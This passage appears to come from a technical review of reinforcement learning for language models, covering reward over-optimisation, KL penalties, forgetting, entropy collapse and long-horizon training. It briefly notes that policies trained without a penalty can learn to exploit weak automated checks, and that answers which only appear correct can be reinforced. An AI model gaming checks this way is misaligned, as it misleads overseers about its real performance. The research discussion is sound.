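Wolf and colleagues used a small policy, but this may matter little for how well their results carry over, because policy size hardly moved the peak in Gao and colleagues' experiments. The small reward models matter more, because larger ones are less prone to over-optimisation, and going from 70 to 160 million parameters already narrowed the differences between methods. The number of labels is also a concern, because the first round had 1,000 comparisons and Gao and colleagues' reward models needed about 2,000 to learn much at all. Pooling reached that number in the second round and the other two methods never did, so pooling's lead could be smaller for a developer who starts with 100,000 comparisons.

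Evidence from larger systems supports collecting new labels more than it supports any particular way of using them. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes repeated rounds of improvement for chat models in production. Its reward models predicted raters' choices in later batches of comparisons only 50 to 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Retraining on a new batch improved accuracy on that batch without lowering it on old ones, which favours keeping the old data. The shift in outputs may not be the only cause of the low accuracy, since two answers from a better policy can also be harder to tell apart. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) used GPT-4.1 as the rater, with pooled labels and restarts, and found that later rounds curbed a bias that earlier ones had amplified but also somewhat reduced response quality.

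Gold-model experiments also leave out the raters' own mistakes. The gold model defines the true reward, so Wolf and colleagues' labels were correct by construction. Random errors alone may not change the results much. When Aouad and colleagues drew labels at random from the Bradley–Terry model, about a third differed from the noiseless ones, and the peak still grew in much the same way. But people can also make the same mistake repeatedly, for instance by preferring answers that only appear to do what they asked. Each round's new labels would then contain that mistake, and pooling them would reinforce it in the reward model.

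## How far on-policy training moves without a penalty

An output the policy never produces gets no grade, so on-policy training can't reinforce it directly. If a policy answers a question 16 times per round, an answer with a one-in-a-million probability appears about once in 62,500 rounds. Supervised training has no such limit, because a dataset can contain outputs the model would never have written. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) argue that this difference keeps reinforcement learning near its starting point even without a penalty. Many policies can solve the same task, and Shenfeld et al. expect on-policy training to reach one with a low KL divergence from the original.

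### The argument for a nearby solution

Suppose a grader passes or fails each output, and the current policy π passes with probability p. Removing the failures leaves a filtered distribution, π_pass. For any policy q that always passes,

KL(q ‖ π) = KL(q ‖ π_pass) + ln(1/p)

The last term is the same for every such q, so π_pass is the closest. The gradient of the average reward equals p times the gradient of the average log-probability of the passing outputs, so each update is a small step of supervised training on the policy's own correct answers.

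Shenfeld and colleagues prove that if the policy fits its passing outputs as well as it can in every round, it converges to the always-passing policy with the lowest reverse KL from the starting policy. The proof assumes that the policies form an exponential family, in which log-probabilities are linear in adjustable scores apart from normalisation. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks generally don't. The proof also assumes that every policy in the family gives every output some probability and that one of them always passes. Read strictly, these conditions conflict whenever a wrong output exists, so the result makes sense only for a limit that the policy approaches.

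Imperfect fits are allowed if their errors add up to a finite total, but ordinary gradient ascent can violate this condition. Suppose B and C both pass in the three-answer example, and each answer has its own score. The fitting error after t steps then shrinks only in proportion to 1/t, so the sum of the errors grows without limit. B's score also keeps rising faster than C's. The table compares the result at 99% accuracy with the closest policy of the same accuracy and with a copy of an expert who always answers C.

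| Policy | A | B | C | Reverse KL from π_0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closest policy | 0.010 | 0.957 | 0.033 | 1.14 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.010 | 0.988 | 0.002 | 1.16 |
| Copy of the expert | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4.61 |

Gradient ascent ends almost as close to π_0 as possible, and far closer than the copy. But it makes C about four times rarer, whereas C is three times more common in the closest policy. Training can therefore keep the reverse KL low and still lose a rare correct answer.

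The argument also doesn't depend on whether the grader is right. If only C passes, the closest policy that always passes is the one that always answers C, whether or not C is a good answer.

### Forgetting and KL on the new task

Shenfeld and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths, chemistry questions or tool use, and a 7-billion-parameter robot model on picking up a can. They compared reinforcement learning without a KL penalty to supervised training, using many settings of each. To measure forgetting, they tested the language models on unrelated benchmarks and the robot on opening and closing drawers.

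The language models trained with reinforcement learning improved at the new task while their scores on old tasks hardly changed. Supervised training lowered those scores, most sharply in maths, where even small gains on the new task came with large losses on the old ones. The supervised models were also learning to write like another model, because they trained on maths answers from DeepSeek-R1 and chemistry answers from GPT-4o.

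"RL's Razor" proposes that forgetting depends on the forward KL from the original model to the trained one, measured on the new task's prompts. For language models, a quadratic curve in this KL explained 71% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.71). The often-quoted R² of 0.96 comes from a small image classifier trained to label digits as even or odd, with any digit of the right parity counting as correct. Forgetting was measured as lost accuracy on pictures of clothing. In this digit task, reverse KL did nearly as well as forward KL, with an R² of 0.93, while measures of how far the weights had moved reached at most 0.58.

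Supervised training can also cause little forgetting if it has the right data. Shenfeld and colleagues computed the labels closest to the original classifier's predictions, and supervised training on them caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. On the chemistry questions, they also tested the effect of the samples' source separately from the effect of using wrong answers. Training only on the policy's own correct answers behaved like GRPO, while an offline method that used both correct and incorrect answers behaved like supervised training.

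### Policies with several modes

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) found the same contrast in Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. The table shows changes in accuracy, in percentage points, for the 8-billion-parameter Llama. A negative loss means that accuracy improved. The supervised answers came from a 70-billion-parameter Llama.

| Training task | Supervised, gain | Supervised, loss elsewhere | GRPO, gain | GRPO, loss elsewhere |
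|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| General knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |

This is surprising because supervised training minimises forward KL, which one might expect to preserve more old knowledge. Chen and colleagues explain the result with simulations in which old knowledge and the new task are two separate peaks, or modes, of a target distribution.

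If the policy is a single bell curve over the old peak, it has to leave that peak to reach the new one, and it loses 0.64 of its overlap with the old peak under forward KL and 0.70 under reverse KL. If the policy already has two bell curves, training with reverse KL can move one to the new task and leave the other nearly intact, while training with forward KL loses 0.12 of the overlap. Chen and colleagues argue that language models resemble the second case. When they placed the new task further from the policy's existing curves, training with reverse KL also began to cause forgetting, so on-policy sampling protects less against forgetting when the model has to learn something very unfamiliar.

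The GRPO runs normally had a KL penalty with β = 0.05, but removing it made little difference, except for the Llama models trained to follow instructions. Models trained with REINFORCE, a simpler on-policy algorithm, also forgot little, though they usually learned less.

Another comparison is harder to reconcile with the idea that the target distribution determines forgetting. They trained the model with supervision on only the correct answers from the initial policy. By the identity above, these answers are samples from the closest always-passing policy, yet training on them for two epochs still caused severe forgetting. After training on general knowledge, the 1-billion-parameter Llama lost 34.6 points on other tasks, and its forward KL was 39 nats, compared with 4 for GRPO.

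The finite dataset is a likely reason for the forgetting in supervised training. It had at most five answers per question, and supervised training keeps making those exact answers more likely even when the model already answers correctly. GRPO stops reinforcing answers to a question once all its sampled answers pass. When Chen and colleagues generated new data from the updated model at the start of every epoch, supervised training reached similar accuracy with little or no forgetting. Refreshing the data this way reduced drift here, although it causes drift in plain retraining.

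Chen and colleagues also question how well KL predicts forgetting. Across their two smallest models, all tasks and three methods, the correlation was only 0.52. Pooling the tasks makes this test harsh, because KL reached 1,255 nats on arithmetic puzzles but never exceeded 61 on the other tasks. Comparisons within a task are more informative, and there KL separated on-policy from supervised training well but ranked the two supervised methods poorly. GRPO, the on-policy method, had the lowest KL and the least forgetting in all six combinations of model and task, but the supervised method with the higher KL forgot less than the other in four of the six.

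Model size also seems to affect how much a model forgets at a given KL. In *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026) trained models for safety and then fine-tuned them on school maths without a penalty. Safety and helpfulness fell as the KL grew, and helpfulness nearly collapsed at about 0.3 nats per token. The larger models kept more of both.

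In Chen and colleagues' GRPO runs, the KL was between 0.4 and 4.1 nats for instructions and general knowledge, but 35 and 71 nats for arithmetic puzzles, even with the penalty. A policy that gives correct answers some probability can reach 99% accuracy at a forward KL of at most ln 100, or 4.6 nats, by making all correct answers more likely in the same proportion. The arithmetic policies therefore moved much further than the task required, although supervised training moved them more than ten times as far.

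### Losing variety near the starting point

Cui and colleagues drew attention in 2025 to the fall in entropy during reinforcement learning. For a policy with adjustable scores, a small update changes the entropy by approximately

change in entropy ≈ −Cov(ln π(y), change in y's score)

where Cov is the covariance over the policy's samples. Entropy falls when the update mainly raises the scores of outputs that were already likely. This is common once a model is usually right when it is confident. If rare outputs earn the most, entropy can rise at first. In the three-answer example with the original rewards, the penalised optimum at β = 0.5 has an entropy of 0.85 nats, up from 0.655, but at β = 0.1 it falls to 0.46.

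Some entropy is lost only because wrong answers are removed. When B and C both pass, the closest policy with 99% accuracy has an entropy of 0.20 nats, and B is still 29 times as common as C. Gradient ascent reduces the entropy to 0.07 nats because it also makes C rarer. An entropy curve alone can't distinguish these two kinds of loss.

*Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025) compares its method with several other remedies. One adds an entropy bonus to the objective. Another excludes 0.02% of tokens from the update, chosen from those that contribute most to the covariance. If excluding so few tokens can make a difference, a few updates must account for much of the loss of entropy. That would fit Qi and colleagues' finding that blocking at most 0.5% of updates prevented collapse.

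In 2025, Yue and colleagues started a related dispute over whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or only narrows the range of the base model. One way to test this is to allow many attempts per problem. In the three-answer example, 100 attempts include C 63% of the time before training and 21% of the time after gradient ascent to 99% accuracy. With the closest policy, they would include it 97% of the time. Learning from its own outputs therefore doesn't have to narrow a model's range.

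Experiments on language models also disagree. Given many attempts per problem, Li and colleagues' model could solve a smaller share of database queries after GRPO without a penalty, while Zhou and colleagues' model could solve a larger share of maths problems after GRPO with the usual penalty. Zhou and colleagues averaged their results over sampling temperatures as low as 0.1, at which repeated attempts vary little, so they may understate what the untrained model could solve at its best temperature.

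The dispute is partly about what counts as within the base model's range. Suppose a solution needs 20 correct steps, and the model gets each one right half the time. It produces the whole solution about once in a million attempts. If training on easier problems raises the success rate of each step to 90%, the chance of a full solution becomes 12%, at a reverse KL of about 7 nats. Every step was already common, but in practice nobody would have found the full solution by sampling the original model. So even if training only reweights familiar steps, it can produce what most users would call a new ability.

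Training can also improve performance on problems it never included, because the same parameters affect every prompt. In *Tmax*, Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model to complete tasks in a computer terminal. With terminal access, its AIME score rose from 72.2% to 93.3%. They report that the model had learned to use the terminal for geometry problems, which the original model did not do.

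### Why developers dropped the reference penalty

According to Lambert, the GLM-5 team removed the reference penalty "to accelerate RL improvement", and Kimi K2, like Kimi K3, had no fixed reference policy. The practice isn't limited to small experiments, since *Kimi K3* (2026) describes a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Lambert also shows a run of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 without the penalty. Over about a million sampled outputs, its reward rose steadily, while its KL from the original model rose and then fluctuated.

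Some developers drop the penalty because it interferes with learning. *Kevin* (2025) trained a model to write programs for graphics processors, with four attempts at refining each one. When its outputs became repetitive and nonsensical, the team tried a penalty with β = 0.001, but the reward stopped improving. Limiting the size of each gradient update worked better. TMax's developers also dropped the penalty because it reduced reward, although it had made collapses less severe.

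Automatic checks also remove one of the original reasons for the penalty, which was to keep outputs close to the reward model's training data. A test that runs a program doesn't become less accurate because the program is unusual, but the test may be poor to begin with. When Ivison and colleagues used another model to review their automatically generated tasks, it classified 76.4% as having checks too weak to enforce a correct solution and 10.9% as giving away the answer. Repairing the tasks raised the trained model's score on Terminal-Bench Lite, a set of terminal tasks, from 59.8% to 65.6%. Without a reference penalty, a policy can more easily learn to exploit weak checks, so the quality of the checks matters more.

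Long tasks with tools created a different problem, because small mismatches at each token add up. TMax tasks took 25 to 30 steps, in sequences of up to 65,536 tokens. Training was asynchronous, which added to the usual mismatch between the sampling and training versions of the policy. Even a TV of 0.0001 at each token allows 95% of 30,000-token outputs to differ somewhere. In a terminal, one changed command can also change the files and error messages the model sees afterward.

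A penalty towards the original model doesn't measure the mismatch between the sampling and training versions. Both versions can be close to the original yet differ on a token that matters, and they can also agree almost perfectly when both are far from it. Lambert, a co-author of TMax, reports that its instabilities were absent below five turns and increased beyond ten. This doesn't isolate the effect of the number of turns, because longer tasks also contain more tokens and give the policy more time to change.

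TMax runs often collapsed after 300 updates. Ivison and colleagues used DPPO's mask, sampled more outputs per task, and calculated the model's final layer at higher precision to bring the sampling and training programs' probabilities closer together. They also made the tasks' computing environments more reliable. To their surprise, that last change could determine whether a run collapsed at 300 updates or trained smoothly up to 1,000. Random environment failures can give good outputs bad grades, so KL need not explain every collapse.

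Training for GLM-5 and Kimi K3 also masks tokens whose probabilities differ too much between the sampling and training versions of the model. *Learning What to Investigate Next* (2026), which trains a model to direct a long research project, combines such a mask with a penalty on the squared log-ratio between the current policy and the version that generated each decision. Tokens outside the permitted range do not contribute to the reward part of the update, but the penalty still pulls their probabilities back towards those of the sampling policy.
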